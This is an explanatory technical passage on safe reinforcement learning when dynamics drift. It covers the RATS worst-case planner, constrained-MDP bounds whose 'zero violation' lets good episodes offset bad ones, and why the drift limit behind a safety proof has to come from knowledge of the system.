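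4. The learner chooses the action with the best result against this opponent, carries it out, and plans again with the new current model.

Suppose a robot's move currently always succeeds, the worst alternative is falling into a hole one cell away, and at most 0.01 of the probability can shift by one cell per time step. For a move five time steps ahead, RATS plans for a 0.05 probability that the robot falls into the hole.

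In the experiment, an agent stood between two goals with holes near both routes, and sideways moves became less reliable over time. A planner that used only the current model always headed for the nearer goal. RATS headed for the farther one because the nearer route could become risky. RATS did better when the nearer route became slippery, but its caution reduced its reward when the farther one did. Its average return depended less on which route deteriorated, and its average over the worst 5 percent of runs was higher.

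RATS is hard to use mainly because its computation grows exponentially with the search depth. For 10 states and 2 actions, a tree of depth 6 has up to 64 million leaves, and one of depth 12 has up to about 4·10¹⁵. RATS also assumes that the current model has no error, which is impossible for a learner with noisy samples because of the limit on renewal.

One could correct for this by letting nature move the probabilities by up to e₀, plus v for every step since verification. Suppose a verified model gives the bridge a fall probability of 0.01, and the safety specification allows at most 0.05. If the drift limit v is four millionths per step in L1 distance, the worst-case fall probability rises by two millionths per step. After 20,000 steps, the planner must stop using the bridge, even if nothing has happened to it. The planner then collects no more data there, so only an outside inspection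 can reopen the bridge.

### Limits on total constraint violations

Another line of research adds a safety constraint. In a constrained MDP, each step yields a reward and a separate utility, and the expected utility of an episode must reach a threshold. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner can achieve both sublinear dynamic regret and zero constraint violation while rewards, utilities and transitions drift.

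The learner estimates the reward value and the utility value of each action. When it chooses an action, it gives utility a weight that grows whenever the estimated utility falls short of a slightly tightened threshold. To forget old data, it resets its estimates at regular intervals, about every 860 episodes for a million episodes and a variation budget V of 10. Its regret over K episodes grows as V^(1/3)·K^(4/5) if it knows the budget. A version that tunes itself by trial doesn't need to know the budget, but its regret grows as V^(1/3)·K^(8/9).

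"Zero violation" is much weaker than it sounds, because Wei and colleagues add up the shortfalls with their signs, so episodes above the threshold offset those below it. Suppose the utility is the probability of getting through an episode without an accident, and the threshold is 0.95. If a learner's utility is 1 for 800 episodes and 0.75 for the other 200, the average is exactly 0.95 and the total violation is zero, even though on average a quarter of those 200 episodes end in an accident. Under drift, the bad episodes may well come in a row, right after a change.

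The guarantee also begins only after a minimum number of episodes. For 2 states, 2 actions and episodes of 2 steps, the theorem requires about 7·10⁴² episodes even if some policy always exceeds the threshold by 1, and more if the margin is smaller.

Ding and Lavaei take a model-based approach in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022). Wei and colleagues list the method's constraint violation as growing with V^(1/3)·K^(3/4). In one of Ding and Lavaei's two scenarios, the learner must know how much the utilities and transitions vary between each pair of restarts.

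*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) avoids the cancellation by counting only the shortfalls. Its bound on the violation over T episodes grows as √T plus terms proportional to the corruption C, which measures how far the rewards and constraints depart from fixed ones over the whole run. This measure suits temporary disturbances better than lasting drift. If a constraint shifts by 0.1 halfway through a million episodes and stays there, the variation is 0.1, but C is about 50,000.

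Like regret bounds, these results limit only a total across steps, so they cannot replace a safety proof, which has to hold at every step of its validity period.

### Where the drift limit comes from

The validity period, the renewal schedule and the worst-case planner all require the number v, which the learner cannot derive from its data. Two worlds could be identical until now and differ at the next step, when the bridge collapses in only one of them. Any data collected so far fit both worlds equally well, so no analysis of the data can rule out the collapse.

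Data can help estimate past drift, but not precisely enough to support a single renewal. In the example with 20 pairs, the learner measures each pair to within about 0.067 in a round of 18,000 steps. It can attribute a difference between two successive rounds to drift only if the difference exceeds about 0.094. A steady drift of five millionths per step produces a smaller difference than that, even though it is almost three times the fastest drift that renewal can follow. Comparing rounds that are further apart reveals slower drift, but only as an average over the period between them, which can obscure a short burst of change.

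The limit must therefore come from knowledge about the system, such as how fast a valve wears or how often the traffic rules change. Mitsch and Platzer reach the same conclusion for run-time monitors. They state that safety guarantees are impossible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model, because nobody can know how early the fallback has to act.

If the assumed limit on drift is too low, the proof becomes invalid earlier than calculated, without warning. For example, the tunnel model has an initial error of 0.05, a tolerance of 0.1 and a calculated validity period of 12,500 steps. If the true drift is three times the assumed limit, the error exceeds the tolerance after about 4,200 steps. The engineer relies on an invalid proof for the remaining 8,300 steps, and by the end the error has reached 0.2. A sudden change can invalidate the proof in a single step.

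If the limit is too high, the learner renews its model more often than necessary, and the planner avoids routes that are still safe. In the example with 20 pairs, an engineer who assumes a drift of two millionths per step will conclude that no sampling schedule can meet the tolerance, even if the world is hardly changing.

A monitor can reveal that some assumed limits on drift are wrong. If the water tank departs from its model by more than the margin before the 100 days are over, either the valve is wearing faster than the engineer assumed or something else has changed. ModelPlex can detect such departures when the sensors take readings, even without a limit on drift. The fallback then starts as early as the readings allow, but Mitsch and Platzer describe this as a best effort to reduce the danger, not a guarantee of safety.
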